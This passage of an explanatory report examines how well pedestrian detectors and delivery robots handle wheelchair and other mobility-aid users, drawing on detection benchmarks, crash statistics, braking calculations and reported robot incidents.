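Zhang and colleagues then trained the network with separate classes for wheelchair users, cane users, wheelchairs and canes. In simulated towns that were not in the training data, it scored 38.0 for wheelchair users and 63.8 for other pedestrians. When the wheelchair and cane designs were also new, the score for wheelchair users fell to 26.0, while the score for other pedestrians stayed about the same (64.7). New weather made little difference. The network had evidently learned to detect the particular wheelchairs in its training images better than wheelchairs in general, which matters because real wheelchairs vary far more than a few simulated designs.

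### Missed, or outlined badly?

A low score in this experiment doesn't necessarily mean that Mask R-CNN missed people, because the score also depends on how accurately it outlined them. Suppose a seated person covers 1,000 pixels and the visible parts of their wheelchair cover 600. If the network marks both as "person", the IoU is 1,000 ÷ 1,600, or 0.625. That counts as a match at thresholds of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 but as a miss at the other seven. A network that found every wheelchair user this way, with no false alarms, would score 30 per cent.

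Training datasets also differ in what they include in a person's outline. Zhang and colleagues point out that Cityscapes annotators include a carried bag, while COCO annotators don't. A network trained on one dataset can therefore score lower on the other because it follows the labeling rules it was trained on.

The problem is much worse for the cane itself, which scored below 2 per cent in every test. If a cane is three pixels wide in the image and the network draws it one pixel too far to the left, the overlap is two pixels and the combined width is four, so the IoU is 0.5, barely a match at the lowest threshold. A low score for the cane is weak evidence that the network missed the person holding it. The COCO network scored higher for cane users than for other pedestrians, in both simulated and real images.

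The networks did miss some wheelchair users, though. Zhang and colleagues show a photograph in which the network found neither the wheelchair nor the person in it, and Huang and colleagues show a wheelchair dancer whom a widely used pose network did not detect. Neither team counted such cases. Huang and colleagues' box scores fell by more than half under a stricter overlap rule, which suggests that inaccurate boxes were common too.

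### Graz: wheelchair users are missed less often than pedestrians

One experiment does report missed people separately from mislabelled ones. Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset of Mobility Aid Users*, filmed a road junction on the campus of Graz University of Technology from the height of a traffic camera. On three days in 2022, 34 able-bodied volunteers crossed with wheelchairs, walking frames, crutches and canes, or with no aid. The team recorded 17 hours of video and labelled one frame every four seconds. They then trained several sizes of the detector YOLOv5, starting from versions already trained on COCO.

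These are the results for the largest version at a confidence threshold of 0.4:

| Class | Labels in the test | Right class | Wrong class | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian without an aid | 3,058 | 89.7% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| Wheelchair user | 1,660 | 96.8% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Person with a walking frame | 787 | 92.1% | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| Person with crutches | 979 | 70.1% | 29.0% | 0.9% |
| Cane user | 540 | 64.3% | 34.1% | 1.7% |

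The detector missed pedestrians twice as often as it missed wheelchair users. It found almost everyone with crutches or a cane, but gave about a third of them the wrong class. Average precision alone would not have shown this, because the lower score for cane users (71.6 per cent at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 88.7 per cent for pedestrians) could also have come from missed detections.

The ranking depends partly on how the team labelled people. Annotators used the labels "crutch" and "cane" only where they could see the aid. They labelled someone a "pedestrian" if the person was far away or their body hid the cane, so the pedestrian class included the cane users who were hardest to detect. The annotators also labelled tiny figures on the far pavement. If 300 of the 3,058 pedestrians were such figures and the detector missed 100 of them, it would have missed about 47 of the other 2,758, or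 1.7 per cent, which is below the rate for wheelchair users. Settling the ranking would require comparing the classes at equal distances.

A detector that divides its confidence between two classes can miss the person. To prevent this, Mohr and colleagues trained a second set of detectors to predict "person" as well as the detailed class. They conclude that this reduced false alarms and missed people by up to half at every detector size. Their table supports this only for false alarms, which fell from 609 to 226 in the largest version. Missed people fell in the two middle sizes but rose from 255 to 295 in the smallest and from 227 to 264 in the largest. The figures for the two middle sizes are also suspect, because their printed results without the extra class are identical in every column except overall accuracy, probably because of a copying error.

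### Why the results conflict

Here are the scores for wheelchair users and people on foot from four outdoor collections, all averaged over the ten IoU thresholds:

| Test | Had the network learned a wheelchair class? | What it had to match | Wheelchair users | People on foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-World, real images, COCO network | No | Outline | 22.5% | 48.8% |
| X-World, real images, after training on real images | Yes | Outline | 28.2% | 39.0% |
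| Graz, largest YOLOv5 | Yes | Box | 73.5% | 68.2% |
| Montréal, YOLOX | Yes | Box | 72.2% | 44.1% |
| Bowling Green, YOLOX | Yes, shared with other aids | Box | 68.0% | 47.8% |

A wheelchair may make a person easier to detect if the detector was trained to recognize wheelchair users as a separate class, because the large wheels and low seat form a distinctive pattern. A detector trained only on a general "person" class may do worse because the wheelchair covers the legs and adds shapes associated with bicycles. The table is consistent with this explanation, as are the results from indoor robots, where Vasquez and colleagues trained a separate class and detection scores were highest for wheelchair users.

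X-World allows a partial test. After the network was trained on real images with separate classes, the gap in scores between people on foot and wheelchair users shrank from 26 points to 11. But wheelchair users gained only 6 points. The rest came from a 10-point drop for people on foot, probably because the network now had to distinguish between several classes of person. In simulation, the network that had trained on wheelchair users but had a single "person" class scored 31.3 for them. The one with a separate class scored between 26.0 and 38.0, depending on how unfamiliar the test was. Training on examples of wheelchair users clearly helped, but giving them their own class had no clear additional effect.

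So the training explains why the gap shrinks but not why it reverses. Most of the reversal probably comes from how the researchers scored the networks. In Graz, Montréal and Bowling Green, the detector had to draw a box around the person and wheelchair together, which make a large, compact target. X-World's network had the harder task of separating a leg from a wheel.

The viewpoint and the size of people in the image also differ. The COCO network in X-World scored 76.6 per cent on large objects in simulation and 14.4 per cent on small ones, and many of the simulated pedestrians are far away. The Graz and Montréal cameras looked down on open ground from a few metres up, so parked cars rarely hid anyone. Both teams also trained and tested at the same sites, with the same volunteers and probably the same wheelchairs. X-World's results on unseen designs show how much a score can drop without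 this overlap.

Researchers could settle much of this with the images that the Graz and Montréal teams have published. They would compare three detectors of the same design: one trained only on COCO, one trained further with wheelchair users labelled "person", and one trained further with wheelchair users as a separate class. For each detector, they would count how many wheelchair users and how many pedestrians got any person box. All three outdoor box studies started from COCO networks but report scores only after further training, so they don't show how well an off-the-shelf detector finds wheelchair users.

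The evidence so far suggests that a detector trained only on ordinary pictures of people does worse on wheelchair users, and that training it on pictures of wheelchair users closes the gap when the view is clear and the wheelchair is similar to those in the training pictures. It is still unknown how much of the original gap comes from missing wheelchair users entirely, and whether the improvement holds for a half-hidden wheelchair 50 metres ahead of a car.

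### Actors, simulators and internet pictures

None of these tests observed a random sample of wheelchair users on real streets. Mohr and colleagues in Graz considered recording at rehabilitation centres but decided against it because of privacy. They argue that blurring faces would not have solved the problem, because a detector could learn to detect the blur. They filmed volunteers instead, and concede that the volunteers move too differently from real users for the footage to be used to analyse movement.

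Posture differs as well. Huang and colleagues asked 13 daily wheelchair users to rate simulated movements, and their comments describe habits that an able-bodied student would be unlikely to imitate. One uses shoulder straps and a high backrest because of limited arm function. Another, who can't use his abdominal muscles, props his elbows on his knees to push himself upright. Either habit changes the outline of the upper body, which is often the part most visible to a camera. Actors also tend to borrow the same few standard wheelchairs, while daily users have chairs fitted to their bodies and carry bags, cushions and other equipment on the chairs.

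Simulators can produce any number of people in any position, including dangerous ones, with exact labels. But programmers decide how the people look and move. Zhang and colleagues set the gaits by hand, and CARLA has only 28 pedestrian figures to attach mobility aids to. Huang and colleagues' simulation has 8,750 different figures but a single wheelchair model, which it scales to fit each one. It fixes the legs to the chair and adds random joint movements of up to ten degrees. Every figure has four limbs, and two wheelchair users with amputations told the researchers they wanted a body model that could be adjusted to match their own bodies.

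Even the realism check was narrow, because all 13 people who rated the movements had spinal cord injuries. Someone with muscular dystrophy or cerebral palsy may move quite differently. The average ratings were 4.7 to 5.0 on a scale where 7 means "without any difficulty".

What a network learns in simulation may also fail to carry over to photographs. These are X-World's results on the real images, for networks that started from COCO:

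| Further training | People on foot | Wheelchair users | Wheelchairs | Canes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 22.5% | Not scored | Not scored |
| Simulated images | 9.2% | 5.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Real images | 39.0% | 28.2% | 33.7% | 0.7% |
| Both | 38.5% | 30.3% | 36.1% | 1.8% |

Training the network on simulated images alone made it worse at recognising everyone. Adding them to real images raised the score for wheelchair users by two points but lowered the score for riders from 17.6 to 9.5.

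Huang and colleagues had much more success. Their computer-generated images alone nearly doubled the box score on real wheelchair users. The reason is uncertain because the two experiments differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is the variety of the images. Huang and colleagues placed their figures in front of randomly chosen backgrounds and varied the lighting, camera and obstacles, so the network could not rely on the look of one simulated world. They also trained it to recognise only people, while X-World's network had to learn eight classes at once.

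Internet pictures show real wheelchairs and often real users, but mostly in clear view, as in the Bowling Green collection. The X-World results for cane users show how large an effect this can have. The COCO network scored 6 points higher for cane users than for other pedestrians in simulation, and 20 points higher in internet images. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 20-point gap to the composition of the internet images, in which people with canes mostly appear alone and in the centre.

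The pictures available on the internet also affect what pretrained networks can recognize. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) includes a small test of OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector. In the best picture of each object, the detector's confidence was about a third as high for ten disability-related objects as for ten others, and its boxes overlapped the true ones about half as well. A fixed confidence threshold would therefore have discarded far more of the disability-related objects, although newer detectors are stronger and the test used objects rather than people in traffic.

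### A test on wheelchairs from other collections

Testers should at least use different pictures for training and testing. Random splits often fail to do this adequately. If someone uploads five photographs of the same wheelchair and three end up in the training set, testing on the other two measures whether the detector has memorized that wheelchair as much as whether it can recognize wheelchairs in general.

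Ahmed and colleagues took more care with their November 2026 dataset for telling manual wheelchairs from powered ones. They trained their networks on 4,362 images from elsewhere and used their own 467 images only to select and test the networks. They sorted the 467 images into 192 groups, keeping together near-duplicates and images from the same uploader, source page or burst of shots. Each group went entirely into either the 273 images for choosing the best version of a network or the 194 for the final test.

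The best network classified 92.1 per cent of the test images correctly. It recognised 94.8 per cent of the manual wheelchairs but only 83.7 per cent of the powered ones, of which the test had 47. When the researchers let it decline to classify the 30 per cent of images with the lowest confidence, its accuracy on the rest rose to 98.0 per cent. This option is useful when a taxi is preparing its ramp, because a human or another camera can check the uncertain cases. It doesn't help with missed people, because a person the vehicle hasn't detected can't be flagged for a second check.

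Ahmed and colleagues tested classification on pictures that all contain a wheelchair, so their test can't provide a miss rate. Their groups are also imperfect, because two strangers may have photographed the same wheelchair and there are no serial numbers to check. The method would still suit a detection test, with one group for each person and their wheelchair.

### Four misses among twenty people

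Suppose a manufacturer films 20 wheelchair users and its detector misses four. The measured miss rate is 20 per cent, but a different 20 people might easily have produced two misses or seven. A confidence interval gives the range of true miss rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For small samples, the Wilson interval works well:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

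Here p is the measured miss rate, n the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.2 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 8 to 42 per cent. Larger tests narrow it slowly:

| Misses | Measured miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0 to 16% |
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 8 to 42% |
| 40 of 200 | 20% | 15 to 26% |
| 400 of 2,000 | 20% | 18 to 22% |

Manufacturers have reason to be cautious about the result in the first row, because a detector that finds all 20 people in a test could still miss one in seven in the long run.

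Comparing two groups takes more people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between miss rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs roughly this many:

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If a detector misses 5 per cent of pedestrians and 10 per cent of wheelchair users, a tester would need about 430 people in each group to detect the difference. In the audit of six street collections, about one person in 1,500 used a wheelchair, so finding 430 wheelchair users would mean searching through about 645,000 labelled people. nuImages has only 35 wheelchair annotations, according to Mohr and colleagues.

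Pairing can reduce the number of crossings needed. A wheelchair user crosses in front of the sensor, and a person on foot follows the same path a minute later, in the same light and past the same parked cars. Only pairs in which the detector misses exactly one of the two provide information about the difference. If it misses only the wheelchair user in six pairs and only the pedestrian in none, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent. Twenty pairs could therefore reveal a large difference, but not a small one.

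### Why a thousand frames are not a thousand people

Counting video frames instead of people makes a small test look large. If each of the 20 wheelchair users is in view for four seconds at 20 frames per second, the test has 1,600 frames. Suppose the detector misses four of the people in all their frames and finds the other 16 in all of theirs. It has then missed 320 of 1,600, and the formula gives an interval of 18 to 22 per cent. That interval is too narrow, because the test still includes only 20 people. The detector failed on four of them, perhaps because of a dark coat or an unusual wheelchair, and each failure was counted 80 times.

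Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per person, and ρ is how similar the results are across one person's frames. If ρ is 0, every frame is independent. If ρ is 1, as in the example, all frames of one person count as a single observation, so the 1,600 frames count as only 20 independent observations.

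The effect can be large, as in the Montréal data. In the longer test recording, Liu and colleagues labelled pedestrians without aids 17,383 times, but in only nine tracks. These labels are equivalent to about 18 independent observations if ρ = 0.5, and only about 90 if ρ = 0.1. Across all nine categories, the recording has 64,678 labels and 35 tracks. The Graz team's four-second spacing reduces the repetition, but the team's 1,660 wheelchair labels still come from at most 34 people. The difference between 2.4 and 4.8 per cent is therefore much less certain than it would be if every label were independent.

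A tester can avoid guessing ρ by drawing whole groups at random, as Ahmed and colleagues did to calculate their intervals. Their program drew 109 groups from the 109 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score. It did this 1,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95 per cent of the scores. The best network scored 0.89, with an interval of 0.83 to 0.94, and the intervals of all three fully trained networks overlapped. For a detection test, the tester would draw people instead of groups and include all of each person's frames.

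### What to fix before the test

A tester who picks the confidence threshold after seeing the results can make almost any detector look fair. Suppose a detector gives every pedestrian a score above 0.6 but gives four of 20 wheelchair users scores between 0.3 and 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5 it misses 20 per cent of the wheelchair users, and at 0.25 it misses none. The tester should use the threshold the vehicle uses on the road, because only that miss rate applies there, and should apply it to both groups and report the false alarms it produces.

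Trying many settings also produces differences by chance. Five kinds of mobility aid, four distances and five thresholds make 100 comparisons. Even if the detector missed all groups equally often, about five comparisons would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Researchers can guard against this by writing down the main comparison before filming and labelling everything else as exploratory.

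The test should also control for distance. A detector might find 90 per cent of nearby people and 50 per cent of distant ones, whether or not they use a wheelchair. If 80 per cent of the pedestrians in the test are nearby but only half of the wheelchair users are, its recall is 82 per cent for pedestrians and 70 per cent for wheelchair users. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the difference in distance. A tester should choose the distances in advance and compare the groups at each one, with the same viewing angle and the same obstacles, both of which Khoshkdahan and colleagues found to affect the miss rate even for people on foot.

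Tests should also vary the lighting. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared how often eight pedestrian detectors missed women and men, and found that they missed a significantly larger share of women at night. A daytime test would not have revealed this gap. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) examined gender, skin tone and body size using both photographs and the CARLA simulator. The same combination would suit tests of mobility aids, because photographs of real people would show whether a gap exists, and the simulator could vary weather and distance while keeping everything else the same.

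The tester also has to define a miss. For safety, any person label should count as detecting a wheelchair user, and a separate figure can show how often the label was right. It makes sense to score each crossing instead of each frame, for example by checking whether the system had a stable track of the person by the time they were 40 metres away. This catches late detections, which an average over frames can hide.

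Manufacturers could run this test. Companies with test tracks already film hired pedestrians, and they could also hire people who use wheelchairs, walking frames, crutches and canes to take part with their own equipment. They also know the thresholds at which their vehicles brake, which outside researchers usually don't. No maker of cars, robotaxis or delivery robots appears to have published miss rates by mobility aid. The public evidence therefore comes from research detectors, and outsiders don't know whether any vehicle now on sale misses wheelchair users more often than other pedestrians.

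## From a missed detection to an injury

Most missed detections hurt nobody, because the vehicle is far away or the detector finds the person a few frames later. Knowing how often human drivers hit people with mobility aids helps in judging how often a miss would lead to an injury, but American records give only a rough estimate.

### Road deaths among wheelchair users

*Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA* (Kraemer and Benton, 2015) gave the first estimate of how often American wheelchair users die as pedestrians. It used two incomplete lists of deaths from 2006 to 2012. The list from FARS, the federal database of fatal crashes, had 185 people coded as wheelchair users, and the list from newspaper reports had 107. Only 37 people were on both.

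So the federal database had the right code for 37 of the 107 newspaper cases, or 35 per cent. If it also had the right code for about 35 per cent of all cases, its 185 deaths imply a total of roughly 535. This method is called capture–recapture, and biologists use it to count fish. With a correction for small samples, the formula is:

deaths = (185 + 1) × (107 + 1) ÷ (37 + 1) − 1 ≈ 528

The 95 per cent interval runs from 409 to 647 deaths. Kraemer and Benton divided the estimate by the number of wheelchair users and the number of years, and got 2.07 deaths per 100,000 wheelchair users a year. That is 36 per cent higher than the whole population's rate of 1.52.

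That comparison doesn't adjust for age. Wheelchair users are older than the general population, and older people die more often as pedestrians whether or not they use a wheelchair. The published rates allow a rough correction, which applies the general population's rate to the wheelchair users in each age group:

| Age | Wheelchair users' rate per 100,000 | General rate per 100,000 | Estimated deaths | Deaths expected at the general rate |
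|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 49 | 3.10 | 1.63 | 106 | 56 |
| 50 to 64 | 2.60 | 1.89 | 166 | 121 |
| 65 and over | 1.85 | 2.42 | 256 | 335 |
| Total | | | 528 | about 511 |

The gap almost disappears. Wheelchair users under 65 still had a higher rate, and older users a lower one, but only the difference at ages 50 to 64 is statistically significant. Men who used wheelchairs had a much higher rate than men in general (3.95 compared with 2.15), while women who used them had a slightly lower rate than other women.

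These rates are per person, however, and people with disabilities go out less. If wheelchair users cross half as many roads as other people their age, equal death rates per person would mean that each crossing is twice as dangerous for them. Nobody has measured how many roads they cross, so their risk per crossing is unknown, but it is probably higher than for other pedestrians.

The estimate has other weaknesses. It assumes the two lists are independent. If crashes that make the news are more likely to be coded correctly in the database, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Kraemer and Benton also left out news reports that mentioned only a "scooter", since it could have been a moped. However, their population figure excludes people in institutions such as nursing homes, while the deaths may include some of them, which would make the rate too high.

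Details were available for 252 of the crashes. About half happened at intersections, and in nearly half of those the wheelchair user was in a crosswalk. Police recorded no braking or steering by the driver in 76 per cent of the crashes where this information was available, which suggests that many drivers noticed the person too late or not at all. Police considered poor visibility of the wheelchair user a factor in 15 per cent.

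Only 48 per cent of the crashes happened in the dark. NHTSA's fact sheet *Pedestrians* (2026) gives a figure of 76 per cent for American pedestrians in 2024. The years differ, but the large gap suggests that better night vision would help wheelchair users less than other pedestrians, and that detecting wheelchair users reliably at ordinary crossings in daylight matters a great deal.

### How crash records code mobility aids

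The ANSI definitions count a wheelchair user as a pedestrian, but NHTSA's fact sheet groups people in wheelchairs and on mobility scooters with skateboarders, as users of "personal conveyances". Its total of 7,080 pedestrian deaths in 2024 therefore excludes them. NHTSA's *2024 FARS/CRSS Coding Manual for Pedestrian Bicyclist Crash Typing* (2026) also distinguishes a pedestrian from a "person on personal conveyance".

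FARS has recorded the type of conveyance only since 2022. NHTSA lists 136 deaths of people using a "mobility aid device" in 2022, 105 in 2023 and 123 in 2024, an average of 121 a year. Kraemer and Benton's earlier estimate averages 75 a year, but it excluded many scooter users, and pedestrian deaths overall have risen since.

In the American travel survey, at most 3.3 million people used a wheelchair or scooter. An average of 121 deaths a year would give a rate of 3.7 per 100,000. The highest pedestrian death rate for any age group in 2024 was 3.12, at ages 40 to 44, so age alone wouldn't explain the difference. But the result depends heavily on the survey, which omits nursing homes. If it missed a million wheelchair users, the rate would be only 2.8.

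The database may still undercount wheelchair users' deaths. Of the 70 newspaper cases without a wheelchair code, Kraemer and Benton eventually found 67 in FARS, recorded as pedestrians with no mention of a wheelchair. People with canes, crutches or walking frames presumably count as being on foot, so their deaths can't be separated from those of other pedestrians. Injury records are even less complete. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center reports that police data may miss 44 to 75 per cent of pedestrian crashes.

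Many traffic deaths among Dutch users of motorised mobility aids have nothing to do with detection. From 2018 to 2022, an average of 38 of these users died each year, about 5 per cent of all Dutch road deaths. Boess, Hiemstra-van Mastrigt and colleagues (2026), in *Wheelchair pedestrians assert participation and normality but compensate more for mobility barriers*, estimate that wheelchair users make up very roughly 1 per cent of the people in traffic. But more than half of the 38 deaths involved nobody else. A car with perfect detection could have prevented only the roughly one third that were collisions with another vehicle.

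### What half a second costs

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and a person is in its path 25 metres ahead. Once the detector finds the person, the system takes 0.5 seconds to confirm the track and apply the brakes. The car then slows by 7 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road.

- During the delay, the car travels 13.9 × 0.5 = 6.9 metres.
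- Braking to a stop takes v² ÷ 2a = 13.9² ÷ 14 = 13.8 metres.
- The total is 20.7 metres, so the car stops about 4 metres short of the person.

If the detector finds the person half a second later, the car is already 6.9 metres closer. After the system delay, only 11.1 metres remain for braking, and the speed at impact is:

√(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 11.1) ≈ 6.1 metres per second, or 22 km/h

The damage rises quickly with each further delay:

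| Detection is late by | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Stops 4.3 metres short |
| 0.25 seconds | Stops 0.8 metres short |
| 0.5 seconds | Hits the person at 22 km/h |
| 0.75 seconds | Hits the person at 33 km/h |
| 1 second | Hits the person at 42 km/h |

Even a good detector can be half a second late (ten frames at 20 frames per second) in detecting a wheelchair user who comes out feet first from behind a parked car.

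A late detection does no harm if the car still has room to stop. In the earlier camera example, a seated person at 37 metres was as tall in the image as a standing adult at 50 metres. On a city street at 50 km/h, the difference is harmless because the car needs only 21 metres to stop. On a faster road at 80 km/h, it needs 46 metres. A car that detected the standing adult at 50 metres would stop in time, but one that detected the seated person at 37 metres would hit them at about 41 km/h, which can be fatal.

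The calculation also assumes the car brakes as soon as it has confirmed the person's track. The test car in Tempe detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and still hit her at 63 km/h.

### Why the same miss can do more harm

In the half-second example, 1.1 seconds pass between the start of braking and the impact. Someone on foot who reacts within half a second and jumps aside at 2 metres per second can move 1.2 metres, perhaps far enough to get out of the way. A wheelchair can't move sideways, so its user can only continue forward or stop and reverse. Someone with crutches has to place them before taking a step.

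Boess and colleagues observed how a kerb can keep a person exposed to traffic for longer. They interviewed 11 wheelchair users aged 19 to 74 in and around Delft and accompanied six of them to a crossing without traffic lights on a road with a 50 km/h limit. The direct route had kerbs of 8 and 11 centimetres, and a longer route had proper ramps. An older man on a mobility scooter took the direct route back, couldn't get up the kerb and stopped briefly in the road. He watched for cars, reversed, took a short run-up and bounced slightly out of his seat as he mounted the kerb.

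A vehicle's software could detect this man perfectly and still predict that he would leave the road at the kerb, when he was about to roll backwards into the lane. Other participants got down the kerb by balancing on their rear wheels, and one had to go into the road on the way back because something blocked the pavement.

The participants wanted clear situations, with a good view from their low position and other road users who followed the rules. They also described trouble controlling their speed and a fear of getting trapped, and said they planned more and took detours to compensate. The sample was small, the researchers avoided busy times, and no automated vehicles were involved. But if people routinely avoid places where they feel at risk, a crossing with few crashes may still be unsafe for them.

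Height also affects which part of the body a vehicle hits. The front edge of an ordinary car's bonnet is roughly 75 centimetres above the road, so it hits a standing adult in the upper leg or hip but can hit a seated person in the chest. The front of a large pickup may be level with a seated person's head. In 2024, light trucks, which include SUVs, pickups and vans, killed 2,990 American pedestrians in single-vehicle crashes, compared with 1,988 for passenger cars.

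Crash statistics don't show that a wheelchair user is more likely to die when a vehicle hits them. Kraemer and Benton report 2.07 deaths per 100,000 wheelchair users a year, and they cite an earlier study that found 31.3 injuries per 100,000 in emergency departments. That is about 15 injuries for each death. For all pedestrians, they cite 76,000 injuries and nearly 5,000 deaths a year, which is also about 15 to one. These figures come from different kinds of records, and the emergency data probably missed some wheelchair users, so they can't rule out a difference in either direction.

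Some harm never appears in crash statistics. A person on crutches may fall while trying to avoid a vehicle that never touches them. A collision too gentle to cause an injury can still bend a wheelchair's wheel or damage its motor. The owner may be unable to leave home until someone repairs it, and a replacement rarely fits as well as a chair adjusted to their body.

### Pavement robots

A delivery robot at walking pace can stop within a few tens of centimetres, so half a second of delay matters much less than it does for a car. The robot is more likely to cause harm by blocking the way. On a pavement 1.5 metres wide, a robot about 57 centimetres wide leaves 93 centimetres, just enough for the largest powered wheelchairs, which are 87 centimetres wide. A robot 71 centimetres wide leaves only 79, so the user of such a wheelchair has to back up or leave the pavement. If one side of a manual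 wheelchair drops off an 11-centimetre kerb, the chair tilts by about 10 degrees, which may be enough to tip out someone who can't use their abdominal muscles.

In *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, mostly wheelchair users, and showed them pictures and videos of pavement robots. All 15 worried about the lack of space, and ten described having to back up, change their route or leave the pavement to get past. One said a wheelchair could sink into wet grass. Fourteen reacted negatively to a picture of several robots together, partly because it was hard to judge whether the gaps were wide enough.

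Nine participants doubted that a robot could navigate around them, because their mobility aids make them move differently from people on foot. Some wanted a sign that the robot had recognised the wheelchair. Three pointed out that a robot that stops to let them pass may stop where they were about to go. Steering around it takes effort and precise movements, particularly in a manual wheelchair. Stopping, which engineers tend to treat as the safe response to uncertainty, could therefore put an obstacle in these participants' way.

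Eighty per cent of them were interested in using a robot for deliveries. They wanted robots to announce their movements and to move off the pavement when told to. The researchers also interviewed eight people who develop or study robots, who said that companies often deal with accessibility only after problems arise. The study shows what people expect and fear, but not how often robots block or hit anyone.

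Han and colleagues recount a well-known incident in Pittsburgh in 2019, when a Starship delivery robot stopped on a kerb ramp and kept a wheelchair user from getting off the road. After she described it on Twitter, the company briefly withdrew the robot from public streets. Some people accused her of "whining" because no car had hit her. The cause is unknown. The robot may have failed to detect her, or it may have detected her while it waited to cross but had no rule about keeping the ramp clear. It is also unclear whether a remote operator played a part.

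Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) describes a collision in West Hollywood on 12 September 2025. Mark Chaney, a disability advocate, was riding his mobility scooter when a Serve Robotics robot repeatedly moved into his path. It then stopped suddenly as he accelerated to get around it, and he ran into it. Chaney says his scooter has malfunctioned since.

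According to Serve, the robot blocked Chaney's path because of the system that predicts what pedestrians intend to do, which is meant to help it give way. It then stopped completely because it sensed a pedestrian close by. On this account, the robot detected Chaney but failed at prediction and planning. Serve has an interest in how people understand the incident, but its explanation fits the video, in which the robot keeps reacting to Chaney's movements. Nobody has said whether a remote operator was involved.

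Chaney says the robot backed into him after the first contact, according to Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*. Serve denies that it reversed, according to Particle.news' *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*. The same article reports Chaney's view that the jolt could have made him fall if he had been on crutches.

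A robot that stops suddenly can cause a collision even at low speed. Serve Robotics says it set its robots to brake at roughly half the acceleration of gravity, so that they stop about as quickly as pedestrians and bicycles do. At 1.5 metres per second, such a robot stops in 0.3 seconds and 23 centimetres. A mobility scooter following one metre behind at the same speed would then reach the robot after 1.23 metres. If its rider takes a second to react, the scooter would travel 1.5 metres before slowing down, so it would hit the robot before it began to brake. To avoid this, a robot would have to account for people behind it when choosing how and where to stop.

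Serve Robotics says in *Our commitments to accessibility* that its robots recognise wheelchairs and people with mobility aids and will "yield or pull off the sidewalk". It says trained operators also monitor the robots remotely and can step in. These are design goals, and the company gives no figures for how often the robots meet them.

Other incidents show the range of things that can go wrong, although none is known to have involved a mobility aid:

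- In March 2026 a Serve robot crashed into a Chicago bus shelter, reportedly because it failed to detect the glass, according to AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics*. This would be a failure of detection.
- Several robots from another company, Coco, blocked a Chicago pavement on a Monday morning in late summer 2026. The company blamed a deployment error that made them all change route at once, as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports. Each robot may have detected everything around it correctly.
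- In Estonia, a delivery robot entered traffic and caused a collision with a bus that injured nine people, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*.
- A woman in Arizona is suing a delivery-robot company, alleging that a robot repeatedly hit and injured her, as Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, reports.

News reports can't be used to calculate an injury rate, because they cover the most striking incidents and don't include the distance the robots travelled. About 100 robots operate in Chicago, and the city has added a category for them to its complaints line, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. If the city also recorded whether the person involved used a mobility aid and how far the robots drove, it could compare the risks for people with and without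 mobility aids.

### Do safer robotaxis protect wheelchair users too?

Robotaxis appear to injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. In 2025 Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano compared 56.7 million miles of driverless trips with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Automation has a smaller but still substantial benefit in ordinary cars. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) cites a study in which cars with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians had a 27 per cent lower rate of pedestrian crashes than cars without it.

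Wheelchair users could well share this benefit. In the crashes that Kraemer and Benton examined, police recorded that the driver failed to yield in 21 per cent, had used alcohol or drugs in 9 per cent and was inattentive in 6 per cent. A robotaxi can't be impaired by alcohol or distracted by a phone. It could be twice as dangerous for wheelchair users as for other pedestrians and still be much safer for them than a human driver. If it cut injuries by 92 per cent for people on foot, and wheelchair users faced twice the remaining risk, their injuries would still fall by 84 per cent.

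But the overall figure can't show whether this has happened. In 2024, wheelchair and scooter users made up 1.7 per cent of the combined deaths of pedestrians and people with mobility aids in the United States. Suppose their share of injuries is about 2 per cent, and human drivers would have injured 100 people over a certain distance, two of them wheelchair users. Robotaxis that achieve a 92 per cent reduction injure eight people, and the result for wheelchair users depends on who those eight are:

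| Wheelchair users among the eight | Reduction for wheelchair users | Reduction for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% |
| One | 50% | 93% |
| Two | 0% | 94% |

All three rows give the same overall reduction. Even the first row, with no injuries to wheelchair users, would be weak evidence that robotaxis are safer for them. If robotaxis were exactly as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers are, and two injuries were expected, there would still be a 14 per cent chance of none (e⁻² ≈ 0.14). That chance falls to 5 per cent when three injuries are expected, which requires a distance over which human drivers would injure about 150 people in total.

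Larger fleets will reach such distances, but the comparison also requires a record of any mobility aid involved in each crash, whether a robotaxi or a human was driving. FARS had the right code for only about a third of the wheelchair users whose deaths made the news, and records of minor injuries are unlikely to be better. If companies recorded mobility aids carefully while police often left them out, robotaxis would look more dangerous to wheelchair users than they are.

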